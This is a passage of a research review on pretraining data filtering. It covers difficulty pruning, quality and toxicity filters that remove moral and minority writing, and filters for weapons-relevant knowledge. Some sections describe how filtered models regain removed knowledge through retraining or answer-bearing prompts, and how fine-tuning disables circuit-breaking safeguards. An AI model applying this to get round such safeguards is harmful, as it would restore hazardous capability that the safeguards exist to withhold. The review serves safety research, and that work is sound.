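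Seo and colleagues tested how much valid but unusual text a filter would remove if it cut both extremes of average word frequency. They added Chinese Wikipedia articles to an English corpus and checked how many fell among the 10% of passages with the most extreme averages. When the Chinese text was 1% of the size of the English text, nearly all the articles fell in that group. Above 20%, only about a tenth did, as expected from random selection. The articles were equally good in both cases, so they looked like noise only because they were rare.

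Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a model can't learn Chinese from a tiny sample. But a small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% is 150 billion, about twenty times the whole dataset that Marion and colleagues used. Seo and colleagues do acknowledge that such filters risk deleting valuable minority text, such as technical papers with rare terminology.

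#### Where the safety-relevant content would fall

None of these experiments tracked moral edge cases, refusals or dangerous knowledge, so their place in the range has to be inferred.

The rule that worked best on the Pile would probably reduce dangerous knowledge as a share of the training data, because much of it is in biomedical papers. Technical sources also became a smaller share of Dolma after pruning, though the drop was smaller. But a detailed protocol might be harder to predict than the average paper, since a model can't easily guess quantities or the names of strains. Pruning could then keep the protocol while removing ordinary biology text. The pruned models did better than the unpruned ones on benchmarks of general knowledge, despite training on a smaller share of technical text.

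Stock refusals are easy to predict because their wording hardly varies. The easiest samples that Marion and colleagues print appear to be mostly terms of service and similar legal notices, where many stock refusals occur. Keeping only the middle or top of the difficulty range would delete much of this text. The score of the locksmith's refusal, however, would depend mostly on the rest of the thread.

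Forum threads about moral edge cases are probably harder to predict than edited prose because they contain typos and broken sentences. Keeping the hardest half of the data would therefore tend to keep these threads, while keeping the middle half could drop the messiest ones. The moral content itself would have little effect on perplexity. If a 200-token post has a perplexity of 20 and changing a detail makes one token fifty times less probable, the perplexity rises only to 20.4, even if the change reverses the moral verdict.

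Scoring text in fixed-length pieces leaves it partly to chance which documents are kept. Marion and colleagues joined all their documents end to end, split the result into 2,048-token pieces and scored each piece. A 300-token post makes up about 15% of its piece, so whether it is kept depends mostly on the unrelated documents next to it.

### Losses that the average hides

Researchers have measured how pruning by difficulty affects rare classes only in classifiers. Classifiers learn from labeled examples and choose from a fixed list of labels, so these results show how difficulty scores can go wrong but don't provide figures for pretrained language models.

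Bandyopadhyay, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2024), in *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, studied the most closely related content. They trained BERT, an older language model, to recognize sexist posts, using 23,541 examples, of which 4,676 (20%) were sexist. They then deleted the hardest or easiest examples, according to different measures of difficulty, and trained again.

Deleting more than 25% of the data, starting with the hardest examples by EL2N, removed most of the sexist posts. The five hardest examples were all sexist posts with scores of about 1.41, so the model was almost certain that they were not sexist. One misspelled "women", and others were sexist only by implication. A moderator would want a classifier to learn from the subtle posts, but their scores were almost the same as the score of the post with the misspelling.

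The same posts can look easy under a different score. The team also used pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much reading a text helps a model predict its label:

PVI = log₂(probability of the correct label with the text) − log₂(probability without it)

Deleting the easiest 20% by this score removed almost all the sexist posts. The formula suggests this happened because the sexist label is rare. Without the text, a model can only go by how common each label is, so it gives "sexist" a probability of about 0.2 and "not sexist" about 0.8. Reading the text can add at most 2.3 bits for a sexist post and 0.3 bits for any other. A sexist post scored as easier than every non-sexist post once the model gave it about a 25% chance of being sexist. The cut removed about 4,700 posts, almost exactly the number of sexist posts in the data.

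The posts were therefore at risk from a rule that deletes hard examples by EL2N and from one that deletes easy examples by PVI. Random deletion was safer, and the team could remove up to half of the examples this way with little effect on performance.

#### Unequal classes

Sorscher and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet. Pruning by any of the scores they tested made class sizes more unequal, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones. Some classes consisted almost entirely of low-scoring images and others of high-scoring ones, so a single cutoff removed a much larger share of some classes than of others. They limited the imbalance by keeping at least half as many images in each class as an equal cut would have left. When they deleted only 20% of the images, accuracy barely changed for most classes and fell slightly more for those the model already found hardest.

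Heavier pruning can do much more harm. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, examined a method that keeps the images whose predictions vary most during training. On CIFAR-100, this method gave one network the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, but among the worst results on the weakest class. When it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely.

Their alternative, also called DRoP, gives each class a quota based on how badly a preliminary model does on it. If r is the model's accuracy on a class and d is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, the fraction to keep from that class is

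d × (1 − r) / Z

where Z is the model's average error rate over the dataset. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, the model's accuracy is 90% on one and 60% on the other, and the developers want to keep half of the images. Z is 0.25, so they keep 20% of the easier class (100 images) and 80% of the harder one (400 images). If a quota comes to more than 100%, they keep the whole class and share out the surplus among the others.

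Within each class, DRoP then deletes images at random. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why with two groups of points on a line, one twice as spread out as the other. The cutoff with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow group and 12.1% of the wide one. Randomly thinning the narrow group to half the size of the wide one moves the best cutoff to a point where both groups have a 9.1% error rate. Deleting the points closest to each group's center also removes more of the narrow group, but the cutoff hardly moves because the points near it remain.

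On CIFAR-100, using DRoP to delete half of the images raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%. Average accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points.

To apply these quotas to pretraining data, developers would have to sort web pages into classes. Broad topics like those Wettig and colleagues use would be too coarse for a quota to protect moral edge cases. For dangerous knowledge, a quota based on the model's error would work against safety, because the worse the model was at virology, the more virology the developers would keep.

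## Quality and toxicity filters, and the moral content they remove

Many developers rank web pages with a quality classifier and also delete offensive pages using word lists or toxicity classifiers. These tools rely on features, such as rough prose or a word on the list, that moral discussions often share with spam or abuse.

### How a quality classifier ranks pages

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

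1. Collect positive examples, a small set of documents that the developers consider good.
2. Draw the same number of documents at random from the web crawl.
3. Compute an embedding of every document and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score each page in the crawl from 0 to 1 by how likely the classifier thinks it is to be a positive example, and keep the top-scoring fraction.

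This procedure defines quality only through the choice of positive examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) report in *What Are They Filtering Out?* The DCLM team's positive examples included answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

An ideal classifier would give each page the score

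score = p₊ / (p₊ + p_web)

where p₊ is how common that kind of page is among the positive examples and p_web is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose advice threads make up 0.5% of the crawl. If they make up 0.2% of the positive examples, a typical thread scores 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If the developers take more of their examples from forums and the figure rises to 2%, the same thread scores 0.8. This may be why comment sections gained share under the DCLM filter and lost it under FineWeb-Edu's in the comparison by Wettig and colleagues.

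Nait Saada and colleagues tested what these classifiers select by training 350-million-parameter models on progressively smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus. They then tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. But beyond a certain point, the models became worse at predicting the classifier's positive examples, except when those examples were the ARC-Easy questions.

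This happens because the formula gives high scores to pages that are common among the positive examples and rare on the web, so the classifier favors the positive examples that look least like the web. When the researchers divided one positive set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the top group and made their predictions on the bottom group sharply worse. Forum discussions are common on the web, so they probably score near the bottom. Adding a few good moral discussions to the positive examples may therefore do little to protect similar pages in the crawl from removal.

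### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

C4 used a simpler filter, which deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. The list originated in a search engine's autocomplete feature. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this filter. It reduced the corpus from 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens to 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens.

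The word list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If a listed word turns up at random once in 10,000 words, the list deletes 4% of 400-word posts and 33% of 4,000-word essays. It is therefore more likely to delete a long discussion of a difficult case than a short opinion about it.

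A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless. It then estimates the probability that a new text is toxic, and developers delete texts that score above a threshold. Developers often use Perspective API, an online scoring service, or fastText, a fast and simple type of classifier. The toxicity filter for the Dolma corpus was a fastText classifier trained on Jigsaw, a public set of labeled comments.

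### How a condemnation can score like an offense

In an invented forum thread, a widow describes the insults her husband used in front of their children, the nights he forced her to have sex, and the two years she spent nursing him before he died. She asks whether she was a fool to nurse him. Some replies call it mercy, and others say she owed him nothing.

C4's list includes the word "sex", so a single use of it deletes the whole thread, including the replies.

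A simple toxicity classifier weighs more than one word but largely ignores how the words fit together. In its most basic form, fastText learns a weight for each word and averages the weights over the text. If "worthless" has a weight of 6, "cow" has 4, and every other word has 0, then two sentences of the same length that each use both words once get the same score, even if one is an insult and the other condemns it.

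| Sentence | Sum of weights | Words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a worthless cow | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| He had no right to call me a worthless cow | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| He had every right to call me a worthless cow | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

The last two sentences express opposite judgments but get the same score. They score lower than the insult only because the extra words dilute the insult's effect. A real fastText classifier can also learn weights for pairs of neighboring words, which might distinguish "no right" from "every right", but only if the labeled comments contain enough examples of the difference.

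A filter that scores passages also needs a rule for what to remove from the page. If it deletes individual sentences, it may remove an insult and leave replies that condemn something the model never sees. Another method scores the page by its worst passage. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Safer Pretraining* when they tested Perspective API on whole web pages. They split each page into 500-character pieces and took the highest score. With this method, one quoted insult can set the score for the whole page, however many replies object to it.

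Larger classifiers can take context into account, but many still have only two labels, safe and toxic. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which such tools may flag because it contains terms like "self-harm".

Writing about discrimination has the same problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a list of hateful terms called Hatebase over web text and found that "slave" was among its five most frequent matches, along with "blacks" and the phrase "married to". A history that condemns slavery almost has to use the word "slave". The two word lists concentrate on sex and slurs, so they probably remove less writing about war than a classifier that has learned to associate talk of killing with threats.

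### What the filters remove in practice

Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist had removed and grouped them by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Some of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The sample was small, and most of its pages were the kind of material the list targets.

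The list also removed some dialects far more than others. According to estimates from a model trained on tweets, it deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists to build web corpora.

Later work examined whose writing counts as high quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Gururangan and colleagues (2022) as evidence that developers' values shape how they define quality filters. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used self-descriptions on personal web pages to study the effects of filtering. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, that study showed that language filters can exclude people who write in nonstandard varieties of English.

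#### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful content out of pretraining data, from trusted sources to word lists. They also found that developers disclose less about their filters than they used to. They found no mention of any such approach for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

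They then ran seven filters on five samples of English web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 pages. To see whom the filters affected, they matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

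| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as positives | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
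| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as positives | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

When people were grouped by origin, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men in every group, apart from one tie. Pornography is part of the reason, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed but was not among the five most common before filtering.

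The quality classifiers had the opposite effect and removed more mentions of men. They also removed much more text, so they have a larger effect on the training data when a pipeline uses both kinds of filter. If C4's word list and the stricter quality classifier acted independently, 64% of mentions of Western women would survive both, compared with 54% of mentions of Western men. Women's share of the mentions would therefore rise, even though the word list alone reduces it. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize the losses among women and point out that the quality classifiers were not detecting harm, so their effect on men isn't a by-product of safety filtering. That distinction doesn't change what a model trains on, which is whatever text remains after every step.

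Quality classifiers are also a poor substitute for toxicity filters. The stricter of two quality classifiers kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the sentences flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier. The looser one kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the flagged ones. Flagged text therefore became a larger share of the corpus in both cases.

The toxicity classifiers also disagree with each other. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. One pipeline may therefore delete a moral discussion that another keeps.

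These figures count mentions of people well known enough to appear in a database. They show that filters with similar aims can have very different side effects, but they don't measure how much moral discussion any filter removes.

#### What human readers would have kept

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* because they asked people to judge what the filters had flagged. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the web and decided whether to remove each one. They could also explain what harm either choice might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged.

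That figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers chose many sentences precisely because automated systems disagreed on them. The students also disagreed with each other about 15% of the time. Still, some mistakes were clear. The fastText toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it. Automated systems also flagged a description of two film characters, one of them a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

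The students' reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and first-person testimony (16). Automated systems therefore risk removing testimony like the widow's. But the students did not always agree on what was valuable. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities and to keep 22 for making sex workers visible, and the two groups included similar advertisements.

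The same paper compares how often the systems flagged mentions of different groups. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, for example, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages show which kinds of text the word list catches more often than the other filters do, but they don't measure how likely it is to remove an ordinary mention of a transgender person.

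The team also tested three guardrails, newer language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. They did no better by the students' standard, since the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Two of the three agreed with C4's word list more than with any other pretraining filter, so they may still depend heavily on sexual vocabulary.

### Telling harmful text from text about harm

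One remedy is to give the classifier a third label. Mendu and colleagues label pages as safe, toxic or "topical", meaning that the page discusses a harm without promoting it. For example, a page about a recovery program for eating disorders is topical, while a forum that encourages anorexia is toxic. They apply these labels to five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

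They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and used it to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Text about harm makes up twice as large a share of C4 as of the raw Common Crawl, and three times as large a share of FineWeb. This is surprising given how many medical and political pages C4's word list removed. Most likely, other filters removed an even larger share of other text. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has relatively more shopping pages, while C4 and FineWeb have relatively more pages about news, health and law.

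The three samples come from different crawls, so the comparison is rough and doesn't isolate the effect of any one filter. "Topical" also covers much more than moral edge cases, including encyclopedia entries on riots and tutorials on computer security, which a quality classifier would probably rank well above the widow's thread.

The kind of toxic text also changes, which the table does not show. Toxic sexual content falls from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.9% in FineWeb, but toxic content about self-harm rises from 0.9% to 1.6%. A page that gives dieting advice to people with anorexia may be well written and contain no blocklisted words.

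#### Where the three labels fail

To check the labels, two experts classified 491 pages by hand. GPT-4o flagged 79% of the pages the experts considered toxic, and the experts agreed with 87% of its flags. Perspective API flagged only 51% of those pages, and the experts agreed with 80% of its flags.

GPT-4o is expensive to run on billions of pages, so the team trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on its labels. HarmFormer did well on sexual content, with a precision of 0.92 (the fraction of its positives that were correct) and a recall of 0.88 (the fraction of target pages it found). On hate and violence, precision fell to 0.59 and recall to 0.44. Most of its false positives were pages that report a hateful statement or violent act without endorsing it. The third label was supposed to capture this distinction, which is hardest to draw on subjects where people writing about morality most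 need to quote what they condemn.

Mendu and colleagues show that the distinction is partly learnable. They did not train a language model on the filtered data, though they plan to, so their results don't show whether preserving topical text improves a model's judgment.

### No direct test of moral judgment

No published study appears to have run an ablation that trains models identically, except that one training set has been filtered for quality or toxicity, and then compares how the models handle dilemmas. The effect of these filters on moral judgment is therefore an inference from what they delete.

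The closest ablation to removing moral content is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which removed text about AI from the training data and measured misaligned behavior and personality traits. Most of the effect came from adding synthetic examples of well-behaved AI, and filtering as well made only a marginal difference. This is weak evidence about moral dilemmas, because text about AI is a different kind of content and the tests did not cover such dilemmas.

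There is better evidence that pretraining matters for moral concepts in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models internally represent five moral concerns, including authority, loyalty and sanctity, drawn from a psychological account called moral foundations theory. Base models already represented all five separately, and post-training changed how these representations were organized.

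This study gives some reason to worry about deleting moral text before pretraining, but also some reassurance. Its models, including Qwen 2.5 and Llama, learned the broad concepts from web text that had presumably gone through ordinary filtering. Filtering could still weaken a rare skill, such as noticing the one detail that changes a verdict, without affecting those concepts.

Later training may also make up for some of the loss. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages that matched the model's moral reasoning. The matches were sparse, which suggests the model was not simply copying. Data from the later stages of training made up a larger share of the matches than of the training data, but according to the paper, this may be because that data explains things in a style similar to the model's, not because the model learned its morals there.

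### Whether large models need the filters

Mohri and colleagues argue that a large enough model with enough training does best when trained on unfiltered web text. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, repeating the data as often as needed. They judged the models mainly by prediction error on three cleaner collections of text.

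On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Models with 15 million parameters trained on the raw pool looked unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on the first four filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw pool started behind but eventually outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The filtered versions ran out of new material sooner because they were smaller. DCLM-Baseline, for example, keeps only 2.1% of the pool, or about 14 million tokens.

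Large enough models even benefited from very bad text. When the team added web pages with their words in random order, most of the mixtures eventually gave a 330-million-parameter model a lower error than the original pool did. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation of why model size matters. In their setup, a model has to learn several unrelated tasks, some useful and some junk, and its capacity limits how many it can represent. Junk tasks do harm only when the model can't represent every task, because they then compete with the useful ones for capacity, much as web text competed with biographies in the experiments of Gu and colleagues.

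#### Extrapolating to the whole web

Larger pools of raw text took more passes to overtake their filtered versions. For a billion-parameter model, the raw text beat RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through a 2-billion-token pool and ten through a 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes.

From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full 240-trillion-token crawl would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training runs and ten times the forecast they cite for 2030. Two estimation methods gave similar answers, but both extend the trend from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. At the larger sizes, the team tested only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM-Baseline. The experiments also used small pools with few duplicates and did not include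 post-training.

#### Why another study favors filtering

The results of Nait Saada and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their models generally did better with stricter filtering. In one case, filtering even beat an ample supply of good text. They used a classifier to select the top 20% of a web corpus, then used that selection as the positive examples for filtering the corpus again. A model trained on the top 1% from the second round scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the first selection.

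The two papers study filtering under different conditions. Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough text to train without repeating any, so their models would have trained on only part of the corpus anyway, and they did better when that part was the best text. Mohri and colleagues kept training until their models could learn little more from the filtered text. The papers also use different measures, which matters because benchmark accuracy can improve while prediction error on general text gets worse, as in the perplexity experiments of Ankner and colleagues. Filtering is probably still worthwhile for developers with today's budgets.

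Neither paper includes a safety measure in its main results, and both use "harmless" in a narrower sense than safety research does. A model with enough spare capacity can learn a bad text without getting worse at predicting good ones, but it has still learned the bad text. Toxicity, refusal and weapons-relevant knowledge need separate experiments.

The argument for raw data is also hard to apply to moral disagreement. Mohri and colleagues expect additional text to harm a model when it gives wrong answers to questions the model will face, such as naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They checked web pages related to four academic subjects and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. The replies to the widow can't be marked against a known right answer, so this check can't show whether more of them would improve a model's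 judgment or only expose it to more opinions.

If developers stopped filtering, the total amount of text about harm would rise, but its share of the corpus would probably fall, perhaps to a third of its level in FineWeb if the figures from Mendu and colleagues are a guide. A model could then learn more or less from such text, depending on whether the text's share of the corpus or the number of times the model sees it matters more for moral reasoning. No one appears to have tested which matters more.

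## Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous knowledge has to remove a very small amount of text, much of it well written, and keep the rest, whereas a quality filter deletes most of the web.

### The arithmetic of a rare target

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, and 1 in 10,000 of them contains dangerous technical information. A classifier flags 95% of the dangerous documents (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones.

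| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Deleted | 9,500 | 999,900 |
| Left | 500 | 98,990,100 |

The filter deletes about 105 harmless documents for every dangerous one, so its precision is 0.9%. To delete only one harmless document per dangerous one, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500.

A million harmless documents removed by mistake are only 1% of the corpus, but they will cluster in subjects close to the target. A classifier for hazardous virology will mostly misflag ordinary virology and medicine. If the corpus has a million biology documents and half of the false alarms are among them, the filter deletes half of the biology documents.

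The 500 dangerous documents that remain make up a share of the data about 5% as large as before filtering. If the classifier misses documents independently, a fact found in only one document has a 5% chance of surviving, while a fact found in a hundred has a 99.4% chance, with five copies left on average. The filter therefore most reliably removes obscure facts, which deduplication leaves in place. Five copies may be too few for a small model to learn from but enough for a larger one.

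The usual test scores for classifiers can hide this problem. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the same recall and false alarm rate, this classifier would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless documents, but only 0.02 on the corpus.

Developers can reduce the false alarms by filtering in two stages. If a keyword list flags every dangerous document and 8% of the harmless ones, and the classifier then runs only on the flagged documents, its 1% error rate produces 80,000 false alarms instead of a million. The real number would probably be higher, because harmless documents that contain the keywords are the ones the classifier is most likely to mislabel.

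### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind and trained language models from scratch with and without it. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, not actual instructions for weapons. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

In the first stage, the filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless. Because the classifier checked only flagged documents, it used 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

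The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more instructional and specialist material. For the web text, the team used only the keyword stage and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. For the later mixture, a strict version of the filter also deleted every flagged document (9.36%), while a milder version kept those the classifier cleared, nearly half of them, and deleted 4.96% of the mixture's documents.

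The team preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of the deleted documents were harmless. The team repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

#### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. The other had 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the choices.

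On the version that scored answers separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Scores on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology did not fall overall.

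Trying to put the knowledge back is a more demanding test of filtering. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The team retrained its filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the target subjects, whereas other researchers had usually undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that the retrained models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one.

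Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the target. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore accidentally remove a post-training safeguard like circuit breaking, but would be unlikely to undo filtering this way.

#### When the prompt contains the answer

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract because they could still use information they hadn't learned in training. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up what the filter had removed.

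Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but not when the team both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood both at once. They point out that someone who can find the right paper might not need the model. But the questions were designed so that the abstract made them trivial, and the experiment doesn't show how well a model that knows little biology would find the right paper or combine several of them.

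The team also tried adding false information to the late-stage training data, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio. The team suspects that text that only sounded like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions, which suggests that even the stricter versions of the benchmark measure more than knowledge.

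### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) targeted a wider subject: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared six kinds of classifier, from word matching to a large language model given written rules. They had no labeled documents to test the classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones.

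The large model did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model trained for the task, which scored 0.94. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

On WMDP questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure it relative to the margin above chance. With four choices, random guessing gives 25%, so

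- margin without filtering = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- margin with filtering = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- reduction = 1 − 5.8/8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable because random guessing scores 25%. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and small errors in accuracy have a large effect on the calculated reduction. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, which gives the reduction an uncertainty of about 5 or 6 percentage points if the two errors are independent.

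At the same filtering threshold, one of several the team tried, performance did not fall significantly on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge, or on ordinary chemistry and biology, where the filter was most likely to remove harmless text by mistake. Chen and colleagues do not give the model's size or the fraction of text they removed, and they left retraining attacks to future work.

The team's most surprising result came from having the large model check what the small one had flagged, which should have improved precision. But models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filter. The team suspects that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones it had used to rank the classifiers. A high F1 on synthetic documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on a real corpus.

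### Deleting tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed only the unwanted tokens from each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens worsened medical predictions as much as filtering documents did, but it did less damage to predictions about biology.

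Rathi and Radford express the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the training compute a filtered model used with the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 as much compute as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much as the one trained with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

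These multiples make the change in predictions sound larger than it is, because error falls slowly as compute increases. If error were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise error by about 56%, and a 30-fold slowdown would raise it by about 19%.

The two kinds of filtering differed less when models were tested on questions. Both brought scores on two medical exams to around chance, though token filtering had the stronger effect on one. The difference was clearer in written answers, where models trained on token-filtered data could produce medical words but rarely used them correctly. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

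#### How much wrong labels matter

Labeling tokens is harder than labeling documents, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computers. Rathi and Radford first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens with weaker medical activity. Labeling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token.

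Even that classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of such errors, the researchers randomly flipped some of its labels before training new models. The first few extra errors sharply weakened the filter, and further errors had less effect.

A poor classifier can still be useful if developers lower its threshold so that it misses very little dangerous text. It then deletes more harmless text too, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, stricter filtering produced models that knew less medicine for a given level of general ability. It also made models of a given size worse at everything, so only developers with spare computing power would want to use it.

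Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies used different post-training methods and measures of recovery.

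### Protein models

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, used the ESM-2 design. ESM-2 models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein sequence, much as a language model predicts words, and biologists use them to estimate the effects of mutations.

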